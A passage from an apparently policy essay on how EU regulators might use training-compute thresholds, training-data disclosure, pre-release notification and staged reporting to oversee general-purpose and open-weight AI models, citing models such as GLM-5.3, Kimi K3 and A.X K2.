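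If the line were raised, Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it, and Kimi K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it. Probably none of the models in the table above would qualify on compute, so the Commission would have to designate open models individually. Leaving Llama 3.1 below the line might be sensible, since newer models have overtaken it. This would be harder to defend for GLM-5.3, because Zhipu delayed releasing the weights for safety testing over worries about the model's hacking skills.

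### What data disclosure adds

Compute measures only the amount of training, so a model trained on chemistry papers and one trained on novels could have the same FLOP total. The revoked US order accounted for this with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Officials could apply that threshold only if they knew what was in the data.

Data disclosure also helps a regulator interpret test scores. If a model's training data included the test questions, its scores could be inflated, and the Commission could designate it for abilities it lacks. *Think Twice* reports removing text that shared runs of 13 words or word-pieces with the evaluation tests. Outsiders could repeat that search on released data.

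Knowing the source of synthetic data would show how far a developer depends on other companies' models. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, SK Telecom used both its own models and "stronger open-source models" to generate some of A.X K2's training data. The compute used to train those stronger models probably doesn't count towards A.X K2's total, so the total could understate how much computation contributed to its abilities.

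Copyright and personal data questions don't depend on how much compute was used in training. A small model trained on pirated books raises the same legal question as a large one, which is why the EU requires a summary of training content for general-purpose models both above and below 10²⁵ FLOP.

### When the weights are public

A company that offers a model only through its own website can switch it off or add safeguards if a regulator finds a problem. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't get them back. The Commission could order a company to withdraw an open model from the EU market, but existing copies would still work.

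A compute notification is therefore most useful before release. Zhipu's delay with GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can finish and test a model before publishing the weights. An official who learned about the model during that period could still influence the decision to publish, while a fine two years later would come too late to change it.

If catching one developer leads it to hold back a dangerous model, the delay may be short, because another developer may soon release something similar with less compute. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and in October that the gap was six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills. It also found in 2025 that models that run on a home computer's graphics card matched what had been the best models within a year.

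Public weights make capabilities easier to check because anyone with suitable hardware can test an open model without the developer's permission. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 and found that it could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. A regulator can learn much more about the risk from that result than from a FLOP total. After release, compute is mainly useful for deciding which open models to test first.

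Other people can also keep training an open model. Several companies could do so in turn, each using slightly less compute than the EU's one-third cutoff for modifications, and produce a much more capable model without any of them taking on a developer's duties.

### Proposals for better reporting

The easiest improvement would be for developers to publish one FLOP figure with a short account of what it includes. That would immediately show whether Kimi K3 is above or below a given threshold, and a breakdown by stage might do the same for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The breakdown would also show rivals how much compute a company uses for reinforcement learning, which many developers now treat as a secret. A total alone would reveal less.

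Erben and colleagues propose that developers give regulators two estimates, one from chips and hours and the other from parameters and tokens. This would help in cases like Apertus, where the two estimates differ by a third, probably because some of the hours belong to another model. Developers would need to log hours separately for each model and stage. Separate logs are easy to set up before training but hard to reconstruct afterwards. Regulators would also learn details of the model's design and how efficiently the company uses its chips, so a leak would harm the company.

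They also recommend that developers report in steps, notifying the regulator three to four weeks before training, sending more detail when training ends, and reporting again when the model is final. The last report would identify models that cross the threshold during post-training. The first would contain little about risk, because there would be no model to test yet. Small developers near the threshold would also have to prepare three filings instead of one.

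If cloud companies confirmed what developers report, false reports would be harder to make, but this would probably require new laws and would expose information about the cloud companies' customers. It would also put more pressure on developers who rent chips than on those wealthy enough to own them. Releasing hashed data and checkpoints avoids this unfairness, but few companies would agree to it while they face copyright lawsuits, and storing trillions of tokens and many copies of a large model is expensive.

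Ansari proposes adding oversight of how people use models after training. Fifteen of the 20 methods in his survey rely on technology that major companies already use. But these methods mostly work through companies that run models for their customers, so they would have little effect on someone running downloaded weights on their own machine. Monitoring individual requests also raises greater privacy concerns than counting chip-hours.
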